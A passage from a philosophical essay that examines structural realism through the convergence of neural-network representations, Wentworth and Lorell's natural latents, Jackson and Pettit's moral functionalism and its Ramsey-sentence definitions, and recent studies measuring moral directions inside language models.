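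A simulated world would allow more control. Researchers could decide which events tend to occur together, train image models on pictures of them, and train language models on descriptions in two vocabularies, one of which uses the same words for things that behave differently. They could then change the world without changing the vocabularies, or the reverse, and repeat the test with different architectures and training objectives. If the shared geometry changed with the world but not with the vocabularies, the third premise would have good support.

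Klabunde and colleagues describe a smaller test of this kind. Researchers generated artificial images that one network represented in the same way as natural images, but in which features that normally occur together no longer did. The network's similarity to a second network dropped drastically on these images, apparently because the two had relied on different features that coincide in ordinary photographs. The models of molecules and materials that Edamadaka and colleagues compared are a more promising case, since many of them learned from atomic positions rather than text. However, much of the data for such models comes from calculations based on existing physics.

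### Reality or human practice

Convergent realists would say that models agree because they are getting closer to the truth. Further evidence from Huh and colleagues fits this view. Language models whose representations agreed more with those of DINOv2, an image model, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This result links agreement to success, which brings the argument closer to the original no-miracles argument. But the larger models had more training and did better at most things, so size could explain both the agreement and the success.

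Landau and Keren distinguish this strong reading from a more modest one, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The derivation from co-occurrence supports at most the modest reading.

*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, proposes an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein observed that the things we call games share no single feature. They overlap in various ways, like the members of a family, and we learn the word by taking part in the practice of using it. According to the paper, the categories that models learn are useful summaries of this kind. Pictures and words go together because people use them together, within limits that the physical world imposes. On this view, the shared geometry reflects a changing practice at one point in time, and the mathematics, which deals only with relations, does not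 need Plato's ideal reality.

The paper is right about the mathematics, and its reading suggests a useful test, which is to train models on text and photographs from different decades. Telephones once belonged with hall tables and directories and now belong with cameras and maps, so if the reading is right, their place in the geometry should change with the practice. A realist could accept this for telephones but would expect relations among the chemical elements, for example, to be more stable. Each reading may be right about different parts of the same representation. The appeal to practice is least convincing for models that learn from atomic positions, because human use has less influence on their data.

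*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models share structure but denies that this structure belongs to fundamental reality. Models can agree about unicorns and Sherlock Holmes, who don't exist, and pictures of dragons can match recordings of a dragon's roar. This is a good reason not to infer that something exists from its place in a shared geometry, since the distances don't show that rhinoceroses exist and unicorns don't. But it is less effective against a realist who cares only about relations. Unicorns are close to horses because of what a unicorn would look like, which involves real properties such as having hooves. A realist also doesn't have to claim that the relations are fundamental, since the kinship between dogs and wolves is a fact about the world even though dogs aren't fundamental.

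### What fixes the content of a representation

Landau and Keren's objection that similarity cannot determine what a representation is about comes from the philosophy of mind. If the same pattern of activity occurs for a dog and for a horse in bad light, we want to call the response to the horse a mistake. But we could equally say that the pattern represents "dog or badly lit horse", so neither response is a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Similarity scores don't help, because they are the same on either interpretation.

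Ruth Millikan and others have answered that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that evolution supplies the function. On this view, neural networks would represent nothing, because they did not evolve, and neither would Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning and feedback, so a trained network could have them. On Shea's view, we can't tell what an activation represents without knowing what the rest of the network does with it. In the experiments with pixels, for example, the later layers used the position of a mark, which would be a reason to deny that the activations represented ships.

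In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) argue that structural similarity can be the basis of content, but only if the similarity guides what the system does and the system can detect its own errors, for instance by comparing several sources of information. An RSA score measures neither condition. It also reduces each pair of inputs to one number, which leaves out how the parts of an object are arranged.

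Holists believe that representations get their content from their relations to each other, so for them, two systems with the same geometry represent things the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the geometry depends on the images we test, so two systems might represent things the same way on one set of images and differently on another.

A structural realist may not need a theory of content. Climatologists can use tree rings to tell which years were wet and which were dry without deciding whether the rings represent anything, and the distances between a network's activations could be evidence about the world in the same way. But climatologists know how rain affects tree growth, and we have no comparable account of which relation in the world brings two activations close together. "Dog" and "wolf" might be close because the animals look alike, because they share ancestors,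 or because people mention them together. Until we can choose between these explanations, the claim that the distances match some relation in the world is nearly as empty as the claim Newman attacked.

Machine-learning researchers may not intend any claim of this sort. Culcu classified five papers by whether they treat the parts of a network as real entities, whether they say people discover structure or impose it, and, if people discover it, whether it is tied to particular data. Three fit structural idealism, the view that people impose structures to organise and predict. One treated only structures as real, and another treated structures as abstract objects and entities as positions in them. None fit structural realism, which Culcu defines as the view that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them.

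The small sample, the single coder and the choice of papers limit this result. The papers cover subjects such as interpretability and explainable reinforcement learning, and none is a study of convergence between networks. Huh and colleagues would probably count as structural realists by Culcu's definition, so the position is not absent from the field.

### Concepts that must survive translation

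We should believe in a structure that survives a change of theory only if we can specify it, map it from one theory to the other, and credit it with successful predictions. Comparisons of networks can meet the first two requirements with a similarity measure and paired inputs. They seldom address the third, because we can't tell from a similarity score whether the models succeed because of the distances they share. Worrall's critics also wanted a way to identify, before the next theory arrived, which parts of the current one would survive, and a similarity score for two existing models can't provide that.

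Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that bears on this second problem. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its data but that isn't itself among the data. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must fully account for the connection between the two parts, so that once we know its value, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. When can Alice be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses? Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure exactly when her variable Λ is a natural latent, which means that it satisfies two conditions:

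- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so either part is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both. We can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

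The proof first shows that Bob's variable must determine Alice's. Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain any information they share, and Alice's variable is shared information because it can be recovered from either part. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, since no dependence between X₁ and X₂ remains once X₁ is known. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob could choose, it must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

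The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and two batches of 1,000 flips. After seeing the second batch, we can be nearly certain whether most of the first came up heads. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then determine the first batch's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. With one flip in each batch, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.92 bits and the theorem would give no useful bound.

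A similarity score requires two models, but Alice can check these conditions in hers alone, even before Bob has built his. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to judge whether a concept is likely to survive into a future theory, which is the kind of advance test that Worrall's critics wanted. The conditions also tie each variable to particular parts of the world, which helps determine what that variable represents.

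Natural latents don't guarantee a shared geometry. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two parts, each one's latent determines the other's, but the distances between values need not match. For example, one model could represent temperature in degrees and another its cube. Two networks might therefore share the concepts that matter and still score low on a measure that compares distances.

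The theorem's assumptions are also strict. A natural latent may not exist for a given pair of observations. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide up the world and on what to predict about it, but image models and language models predict different things. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it often should, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two parts, and a system with limited capacity would benefit from using it. A natural latent is also useful to a system that has to work when some of its inputs are missing.

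Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on the data, as the marked photographs of Dujmović and colleagues show. Let X₁ be the position of the pixel and X₂ the rest of the picture. The category can be inferred from either one, and it determines the pixel's position. The category is therefore approximately a natural latent for these photographs, but it stops being one when the pixel is removed. The guarantee doesn't extend to data in which the two parts are no longer connected in the same way.

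An empiricist like van Fraassen might accept all of this. Redundancy makes a natural latent a function of the observations, so someone who believes in the observations can calculate the latent's value without believing in anything behind them. In the gas example, the "observations" are the detailed states of the molecules, which nobody can see, but the theorem assumes these states and gives us no reason to believe in them.

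Researchers could still look for natural latents in networks. They could check whether some variable in an image model can be recovered from either half of a scene and accounts for what the two halves have in common. They could then test whether a language model's representation of a description of the scene determines the same variable. If it did, even for scenes unlike those in the training data, this would be better evidence of a shared relation in the world than any similarity score so far.

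## Moral functionalism as a structural realism about morality

A structural realist about morality would hold that when one moral outlook replaces another, we should believe in the relations they share and suspend judgement about what rightness or goodness is in itself. Nobody seems to have defended this view under that name. The closest view in metaethics is moral functionalism, which Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have defended since the 1990s. They argue that moral terms get their meanings from their places in a network of shared beliefs. Whether this amounts to structural realism depends partly on how much structure morality has, and on whether any of it survives a change of outlook, as Fresnel's equations survived when physicists abandoned the ether.

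### What might survive a change of moral outlook

"Better than" has the same formal features in almost any moral outlook. Nothing is better than itself, and if honesty is better than flattery and flattery is better than cruelty, then honesty is better than cruelty. But "heavier than" has these features too, and they don't determine which things are better. We can rank five options from best to worst in 120 ways, all of which have these features.

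"Obligatory", "permissible" and "wrong" are also linked. An act is obligatory if it would be wrong not to do it, and permissible if it isn't wrong. The next table shows how common sense and classical utilitarianism might judge four acts. Classical utilitarians believe that we ought always to do whatever produces the most happiness.

| Act | Common sense | Classical utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing someone for fun | Wrong | Wrong |
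| Breaking a trivial promise to save a life | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Giving most of one's income to people who need it more | Optional | Obligatory |
| Punishing an innocent person when this would do the most good | Wrong | Obligatory |

Both columns respect the links, but so do all 3⁴ = 81 ways of classing the four acts as obligatory, optional or wrong. Even a moral revolution could not break a link. The same links hold in chess, where a move is compulsory if the rules forbid every alternative.

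A link between "best" and "permissible" has more content. Jackson and Pettit (2023) point out in *Moral Functionalism* that people who deny that we must always do what is best would probably still allow that doing what is best is always permissible. But someone who thinks it wrong to punish the innocent, even when this has the best results, can accept the link only if "best" describes acts and not their results. For a utilitarian, the best act is the one with the best results. So someone whose moral outlook changes may still accept the sentence but mean something different by "best".

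Patterns of verdicts are a better candidate for the structure that moral theories share. Utilitarians and their critics agree about torture, though they might have disagreed. Some verdicts have also survived large historical changes. People in slave-owning societies generally thought it wrong to kidnap a neighbour and sell him, and abolitionists could keep this judgement while arguing that it applied to everybody. The old verdict survives as a special case of the new one, much as Newton's formula for kinetic energy still holds approximately at low speeds.

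However, Fresnel's equations also predicted phase shifts that he could then measure, and it is hard to find anything comparable in ethics. We might learn from experiments how popular utilitarianism is, as Jackson and Pettit remark, but not whether it is true. Philosophers test a moral theory against their considered judgements about cases, and those judgements belong to the outlook they are testing.

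*A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation* (Zhong, 2010) discusses whether moral facts help to explain things we can describe in non-moral terms. Peter Railton, Nicholas Sturgeon and others think they do, while Gilbert Harman and others deny it. If the injustice of an institution helps to explain why people rebelled against it, a belief about injustice could yield a successful prediction. Zhong sides with Railton and Sturgeon, but as long as the question is open, we have less reason to believe a moral verdict that survives than to believe Fresnel's ratios.

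### The three kinds of clause

Jackson and Pettit use "folk morality" for people's beliefs about which acts are right and wrong, how to reason about such matters, and how moral opinions affect behaviour. It has three kinds of clause. Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, internal-role clauses connect moral terms with each other, and output clauses connect moral beliefs with what people do.

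| Clause | Example | A common complaint about utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Killing is typically wrong | It permits punishing people we know to be innocent |
| Internal role | What is best is always permissible | It makes the best option compulsory, however demanding |
| Output | People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians | Nobody could live up to it |

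Philosophers disagree about the details. Some think that anyone who believes they ought to do something must be at least inclined to do it, while others think only that people often act on such beliefs. Even saying exactly which claims count as moral is "strikingly hard", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Jackson and Pettit need only the general picture, which few people would dispute.

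Jackson and Pettit's simplest argument is based on the complaints in the last column. Critics attack utilitarianism by showing that it conflicts with clauses of all three kinds, and utilitarians reply that the conflicts disappear, or stop troubling us, when we think more carefully. If utilitarians could show this in every case, Jackson and Pettit say, it would be "game over". According to moral functionalism, this is because utilitarianism would then make true the clauses that give moral terms their meaning.

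This is a reasonable explanation but not the only one. Doctors also argue about a diagnosis by asking how well it fits the symptoms, and they would usually accept one that fitted them all. It doesn't follow that the symptoms define the disease. Similarly, our judgements about punishment and promises might be evidence about what is right without fixing what "right" means.

Jackson and Pettit's second argument is about how we learn moral words. Parents point out examples of good and bad behaviour, teach children how to reason about them, and show them what to do in response. This training covers all three kinds of clause. It can also explain how an English speaker and a Croatian speaker can disagree about what is morally good. Neither intends to mean what the other means, but "morally good" and "moralno dobro" have similar places in the two networks.

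A rival theory holds that moral terms refer to whatever properties causally regulate our use of them, much as Hardin and Rosenberg held that "ether" referred to whatever caused the optical phenomena. Jackson rejects such theories in *On ethical naturalism and the philosophy of language* and offers the network account instead.

### The Ramsey sentence of folk morality

To state the view precisely, Jackson and Pettit write folk morality as one long sentence T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where the Ms are all its moral terms. Its Ramsey sentence is

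∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ).

If xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness", the definition of "right" is

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)].

According to moral functionalism, to be right is to have the property that fills the "rightness" place in folk morality. "Good", "permissible" and other moral terms are defined in the same way.

A very small folk morality with two moral terms might have these clauses:

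- Keeping a promise is usually right, and needless killing is usually wrong.
- No act is both right and wrong.
- People tend to avoid acts they believe to be wrong.

Its Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties such that promise-keeping usually has the first, needless killing usually has the second, no act has both, and people tend to avoid acts they believe have the second. An act is right if it has the first property.

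The right-hand side of the definition contains no moral terms, and Jackson and Pettit use this to explain why the moral supervenes on the non-moral. Supervenience means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some way we could describe without moral terms. If one theft is wrong and another isn't, there must be some further difference between them; perhaps the second thief was starving. Almost everyone accepts supervenience, and it follows from the definition, at least if the properties that fill the roles depend on non-moral facts.

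Jackson and Pettit take T to be mature folk morality, the theory that people would converge on after removing the inconsistencies and the attitudes they came to reject, and define moral terms by their roles in it. Existing folk morality is not good enough because it may contain prejudices, and because people's first responses to different versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save several people by killing one, often conflict.

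Mature folk morality raises the same difficulty about hindsight as Worrall's retained structure. We can't yet say which clauses belong to it, because it is by definition whatever we end up with. For a theory of meaning, the difficulty is that if the meaning of "wrong" depends on the outcome of an unfinished debate, people who use the word today don't fully know what they mean by it. Jackson and Pettit could reply that people often understand a word without being able to define it.

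### How close this is to Worrall's view

Moral functionalism and Worrall's structural realism both use Ramsey's device to replace some terms with variables. Worrall keeps the observational terms, and Jackson and Pettit keep all the non-moral ones. In both cases, we know the replaced terms by their places in a network.

But Worrall's view is about how much of a theory to believe, while Jackson and Pettit's is about what moral words mean, and one can accept theirs without believing that anything is right or wrong. Moral functionalism implies moral realism only if the Ramsey sentence of mature folk morality is true. Someone who thinks that believing an act to be right must itself involve wanting someone to do it, and that no actual property meets this requirement, could use the definition of "right" to argue that nothing is right. J. L. Mackie's error theory depended partly on such strict requirements.

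The two views also differ about what we can know. Worrall thinks that we know light's structure but not its nature. Jackson and Pettit regard ethics as a search for the properties that fill the moral roles, and they expect that we can find them. If the utilitarians won the argument, rightness would turn out to be the property of producing the most happiness, and we would know its nature.

Zhong's version of moral functionalism is somewhat closer to a structural view. Arsenic and cyanide have different chemical properties, but both are poisonous because each has some property that kills people who swallow it. Zhong thinks rightness is likewise the property of having some property that fills a certain role, so finding out what fills the role in a particular case would not tell us what rightness is. Zhong also thinks we need empirical investigation, as well as reflection on our concepts, to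 discover what the role is.

Jackson and Pettit have a counterpart to the no-miracles argument, though they don't begin from the history of abandoned moral theories as Worrall begins from abandoned physics. Moral language helps people who live together settle competing claims and cooperate. Jackson and Pettit find it "very hard to believe that this is an accident", and infer that moral terms probably pick out real properties that we can reason about and that make things go better when we promote them.

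Van Fraassen's reply to the original argument seems to work at least as well here. Communities may have dropped ways of talking that didn't help them cooperate, so the ones that remain would be useful whether or not they described anything. Rules of etiquette are useful too, but few people infer that politeness is a property independent of our customs. Jackson and Pettit could accept this, because their argument requires only that moral terms mark some real difference between acts, and that difference could be whether an act helps people cooperate. But many moral realists want a much stronger conclusion.

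Moral functionalism becomes a structural realism only if we add that the Ramsey sentence of mature folk morality is true and that we cannot find out which properties make it true. Jackson and Pettit give no reason to accept the second claim, and their approach to ethics assumes it is false.

### When more than one set of properties fits

The definition of "right" works only if a single set of properties fills the moral roles. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that if the roles in folk morality are loose enough to guarantee that some set of properties fills them, more than one set may fill them.

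The small folk morality shows what would go wrong. Here are two pairs of properties that could satisfy it.

| | First property ("right") | Second property ("wrong") |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness pair | Producing at least as much happiness as any alternative | Producing less happiness than some alternative |
| Rights pair | Violating nobody's rights | Violating somebody's rights |

We can grant that promise-keeping usually has the first property in each pair, that needless killing usually has the second, and that people tend to avoid acts they believe have the second. No act can have both properties from the same pair. Now suppose that punishing an innocent person would produce the most happiness. This act has the first property of the happiness pair, so it is right by the definition. It also has the second property of the rights pair, so it is wrong by the corresponding definition of "wrong".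 The act is therefore both right and wrong, which contradicts the clause that no act is both.

If we instead require that only one pair satisfy the clauses, the requirement fails and nothing is right or wrong. We could add a clause to rule out one pair, for example that punishing an innocent person is always wrong. But each added clause makes it more likely that no pair will satisfy them all. If we also add that producing the most happiness is never wrong, and punishing an innocent person sometimes produces the most happiness, then no pair fits.

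This is a milder problem than Newman's objection, because the input clauses mention particular kinds of act and so exclude most sets of properties. But they still allow artificial properties, such as one defined by listing acts so that every clause comes out true. Jackson and Pettit would presumably reject such a property, since they say that a word like "house" applies to things because of what they are like, not merely because they are on a list. The Ramsey sentence doesn't contain this restriction, so someone has to add it, much as Lewis added natural properties to protect scientific theories from Newman's objection.

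Jackson and Pettit offer two answers to the more general worry that people's moral beliefs are too various to define a single set of properties. The optimistic answer is that careful reflection will bring people into agreement. They observe that philosophers who publish books on ethics must think they have some chance of persuading their readers, which shows that many philosophers are optimists but doesn't show that their optimism is correct.

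Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2023), in *The revenge of Moral Twin Earth*, gives a reason for doubt. He argues that if moral properties are whatever satisfies important human needs, two quite different families of properties might qualify equally well. Before Europeans reached the Americas, people there could live well on potatoes, corn and game, and people in Southeast Asia on rice, fish and greens. Similarly, a society with strict duties of promise-keeping and a society that tried to maximise welfare might both satisfy their members' needs. If both codes did this perfectly, their supporters would still disagree after learning all the facts. The problem is worse for ethics than for nutrition, because the two codes can conflict over whether to break a promise, while the two diets involve no such conflict.

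In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) says he used to think our shared moral concepts were vague enough to be neutral between utilitarianism and deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. If so, properties of both kinds could fit those concepts, as Williamson feared. Smith now thinks ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. But he also argues that the world contains agents who can know things and act on their desires, and that this basic fact supports a deontological theory. This argument might give us a way to choose between the candidates, though it goes beyond what the folk believe.

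The pessimistic answer is that there may be several mature folk moralities, which overlap but give moral terms slightly different meanings. People could still disagree about many questions, but some of their disagreements would be verbal. Jackson and Pettit accept that this is a real drawback. They add that every theory of moral language has to allow for this possibility, since what a person means by a word is always an empirical question. This is a fair reply to the charge that functionalism is worse off than its rivals, but it leaves open which act we should call right.

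In *Moral Functionalism, Quasi-Relativism, and the Plan*, Denis Robinson asks how two people could genuinely disagree about morality without either being at fault. He starts from Ramsey's example of a merely apparent disagreement, in which one man says he went to Grantchester and another replies that he didn't, meaning that he himself didn't go. Robinson proposes quasi-relativism as an alternative to Jackson's view.

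Jackson and Pettit also say that the properties need only fill the roles "near enough". When physicists split the atom, they sensibly gave up the clause that atoms are indivisible instead of concluding that there were no atoms. They point out that Mackie argued that nothing fills the moral roles, then spent the second part of the same book discussing how to live, as if something nearly filled them. The looser standard helps if no properties satisfy every clause of folk morality. But it aggravates Williamson's problem, because the more clauses we allow a property to miss, the more properties will qualify. In the example, both pairs would qualify again if we allowed each to miss one clause.

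Daniel Nolan describes the general method in *Platitudes and Metaphysics*. Philosophers collect widely accepted claims about a subject, use them to define a role, and look for the "best deserver", the thing that meets most of the claims or the most important ones. Sometimes several things fit the role equally well. Nolan says weighing the claims "remains more of an art than a science", which is a weakness if the weighting determines whether it is right to punish an innocent person.

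Another way to break the tie is to prefer the more natural set of properties. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, associates this proposal with Mark van Roojen and others, and repeats an objection from Matti Eklund. Two communities might use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word might happen to pick out a more natural property because all the food they like contains a certain chemical element. We wouldn't conclude that this community has better taste. Similarly, if the happiness pair were more natural than the rights pair, this might settle what "right" refers to, but it would be odd to punish an innocent person for that reason.

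### The permutation problem

The relations in a network can also fail to distinguish its members. Smith called this the permutation problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and it is easiest to illustrate with colours.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen holds that red is the property that disposes things to look red, and that green is the property that disposes things to look green. If we replace the colour words with variables, both definitions become "x is the property that disposes things to look x", and nothing distinguishes red from green. This isn't a problem for Cohen, because he uses "looks red" for a particular kind of experience, and people who have had that experience know which one he means, although they don't know this from the network of definitions.

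We might hope to distinguish the colours by their relations to each other. Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue are equally spaced around a circle, in that order.

| Claim | After swapping "red" and "green" |
|---|---|
| Red is opposite green | Green is opposite red |
| Yellow is opposite blue | Yellow is opposite blue |
| Red is as close to yellow as to blue | Green is as close to yellow as to blue |
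| Green is as close to yellow as to blue | Red is as close to yellow as to blue |

The swap leaves us with the same four claims. Eight ways of assigning the names keep all these relations, just as the four inputs at the corners of a square had eight perfect pairings. Real colours are probably less symmetrical, as Kawakita and colleagues' colour-matching study suggested.

The claim that ripe tomatoes are red would settle the matter, since it becomes false if we swap the colour words. But it doesn't seem to be part of the meaning of "red". If every tomato turned blue tomorrow, red would still be the same colour, and people who have never seen a tomato can understand "red".

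Some moral terms are just as symmetrical. Let an act be optional if it is neither obligatory nor wrong.

| Claim | After swapping "obligatory" and "wrong" |
|---|---|
| An act is obligatory if and only if omitting it is wrong | An act is wrong if and only if omitting it is obligatory |
| No act is both obligatory and wrong | No act is both wrong and obligatory |
| An act is optional if and only if it is neither obligatory nor wrong | An act is optional if and only if it is neither wrong nor obligatory |

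Each claim on the right is true whenever its partner on the left is. A morality that required torture and forbade people to keep their promises would satisfy all of them. We can also swap "better" and "worse" without changing their formal features. The links most certain to survive any change of moral outlook are therefore not enough to distinguish morality from its reverse.

Jackson and Pettit's input and output clauses prevent this reversal. People who believe that an act is obligatory tend to do it, and if we swap the terms, this becomes the false claim that people tend to do what they believe to be wrong. The swap would also make needless killing typically obligatory. So the problem doesn't refute moral functionalism, but it does show how heavily the theory depends on these clauses.

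Output clauses are less useful for distinguishing terms that affect behaviour in the same way. People tend to avoid acts they consider cruel or unfair, and both kinds are usually wrong. To distinguish cruelty from unfairness, we have to mention examples, such as tormenting an animal or favouring one's friends in an exam. These are input clauses, and they raise the same question as the tomato case, whether examples belong to the meaning of a word.

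The answer depends on what we count as a platitude, the usual name for a claim that helps define a role. Under what Nolan calls the strict conception, a platitude must be central to the subject and nearly beyond dispute. He gives Smith's book as an example, which may explain why Smith takes the permutation problem seriously. Few input clauses in ethics are beyond dispute, so a strict network will have few of them and may be too symmetrical. A looser network can include many more examples and identify its properties more firmly, but people who reject enough of those examples no longer mean the same thing by "wrong".

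Jackson and Pettit consider the objection that when we argue about whether killing is always impermissible except in self-defence, the meaning of "impermissible" seems to stay the same whichever side wins. They answer that we use words to express how we take things to be, so we cannot entirely separate a word's meaning from the verdicts we give with it. They compare "impermissible" to "poisonous". Two people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous.

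The comparison fits utilitarians and Kantians if they agree about the role of rightness and disagree only about which property fills it. However, the role includes clauses about punishment, promises and killing, and they disagree about some of these too. Jackson and Pettit's best defence is that people will have dropped or accepted the disputed clauses by the time folk morality is mature. So the answer to this problem, like the answer to Williamson's, depends on whether people's moral views would converge.

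### Whether the properties must be natural

Jackson and Pettit hope to give a naturalistic account of morality, one that adds nothing mysterious to the world science describes. Van Roojen objects that a Ramsey sentence cannot guarantee this. Even if it is true and contains only naturalistic words and variables, the properties that satisfy it might not be natural. He also doubts that Jackson and Pettit can keep their functionalist definition and still explain in what sense the properties are natural.

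Functionalism about the mind is a close parallel, since it doesn't imply that the mind is physical. If pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes people wince, then a state of an immaterial soul could be pain, provided that injuries affected the soul and the soul affected the face. Jackson and Pettit mention this parallel. G. E. Moore thought that goodness was a non-natural property, and they imagine a follower of his claiming that the properties that fill the moral roles can be described only in moral terms.

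They reply that their definition already rules this out, because it specifies each moral property without using any moral terms. They concede that the properties might not appear in the natural sciences. This reply seems to prove less than they want. "The property Moore thought about most in 1903" also contains no moral terms and might well pick out goodness, but it doesn't reveal what goodness is or make it natural. A Moorean can agree that we can pick out goodness by its role and still insist that only moral terms express its nature.

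Zhong counts a property as reducible only if it is identical to one that a descriptive science such as biology or psychology investigates. If it were enough that we can specify the property without moral terms, Ramsey's method would reduce every moral property. He thinks moral properties are natural, because we can study them empirically, but not reducible in his sense, because the role of each one essentially involves other moral properties.

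Jackson and Pettit have other objections to the Moorean. They see no reason to believe that anything has such non-natural properties. If some things did, it would be hard to explain how we know which ones, or how English and Croatian speakers came to talk about the same property. Every good act is good because of something non-moral about it, such as making someone happy or keeping a promise, so it is hard to believe that goodness is a wholly separate property. These objections have some force, but they don't depend on the Ramsey sentence.

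In his earlier work, Jackson also argued from supervenience that every moral property applies to exactly the same things as some descriptive property. Roughly, we could describe every possible right act completely in non-moral terms and join the descriptions with "or". The result would be infinitely long, but it would apply to all the right acts and no others. Williamson replies that the conclusion follows only from stronger forms of supervenience than the one Jackson relies on, and that these stronger forms are more doubtful.

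A structural realist about morality could welcome van Roojen's objection. If the Ramsey sentence leaves open whether moral properties are natural, we could believe the sentence and suspend judgement about their nature, as Worrall does about light. This would be a coherent position between Jackson and Pettit's naturalism and Moore's non-naturalism.

It would be less comfortable than Worrall's position, though. We can use Fresnel's ratios without deciding what light is, and suspending judgement about whether rightness is natural may be equally harmless. But if we also suspend judgement between the happiness pair and the rights pair, we can't say whether to punish the innocent person, which is one of the questions we wanted a moral theory to answer.

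## What a shared moral geometry would and would not show

Language models learn from a great deal of moral argument, and researchers can measure how the models arrange what they have learned. If separately trained models arranged torture, theft, gifts and rescues in the same pattern, a structural realist about morality might take this as evidence that the pattern doesn't just reflect a single culture or theory. Researchers haven't yet established that models share such a pattern, and even that finding would support less than a realist might hope.

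### Measurements inside language models

The search began with BERT, an early language model. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which BERT's representations of these questions varied most. This "moral direction" accounted for 25.64 per cent of the variance. An act's moral score is its position along the direction, on a scale where killing people gets −1 and killing time gets 0.4. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online.

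But when Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs at random, the main direction accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variance and correlated at best moderately with people's answers. A moral axis therefore dominated only among acts the researchers had chosen to range from clearly good to clearly bad. They also warn that such models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong".

Later studies mostly use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for the first five in fourteen models from four families. To get a direction for care, for example, they averaged a layer's activations over scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts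 that people had labelled as being about care lay further along this direction than a baseline. In the seven models without instruction tuning, every foundation passed this test, but the typical shift was only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even at the best layer, so the two groups of posts overlapped heavily.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between such directions in three models from the OLMo family. Each direction came from pairs of moral and neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. In the smallest model, the six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 (an angle of about 75 degrees). Six directions for non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammatical number, had an average cosine of 0.013 and were almost perpendicular. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but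 it could be emotional charge, which the experiment didn't separate from moral content.

The averages were similar in the other two models, but two sets of angles can have the same average without matching angle by angle. The directions also depended a lot on the sentences used to derive them. When Reblitz-Richardson derived them again in the largest model from thirty independently written scenarios, the new directions had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the old ones. Moral psychologists group care, fairness and liberty together, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together, but these groups didn't appear in the angles. This is weak evidence against the grouping, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two threes, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

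These directions distinguish moral subjects but not verdicts, so a post about loyalty might praise a friend or condemn a traitor. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) separated virtue from vice in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. Using crowd-sourced judgements about everyday acts, they averaged a model's activations over the clearest virtues and over the clearest vices for each foundation. The cosine between the two averages should be negative if the model represents virtue and vice as opposites.

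| Foundation | Average cosine, virtue and vice | Models with a positive cosine, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 |

In most models, caring acts and harmful acts lie in broadly the same direction from the average act, presumably because both involve people who are vulnerable or hurt. Li and colleagues also tested whether acts people consider more typical of a category lie closer to its average. The correlation averaged 0.37 at each model's best layer and never exceeded 0.55.

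These studies mostly compare models with people, not with each other, and two models could each match people poorly but still match each other closely. The closest work to a direct comparison is about emotion. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) uses short stories about nine emotions to derive a pleasant-to-unpleasant axis for each of fourteen models. The correlation between models was 0.995 within the Qwen3 family but only 0.585 across families. If moral axes behave the same way, much of the agreement between models may come from data and training methods shared within a family.

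| Study | What it measures | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | The position of an act on one axis | All other differences between acts |
| Yu and colleagues | How far a text lies along the direction for its subject | Whether the text approves or condemns |
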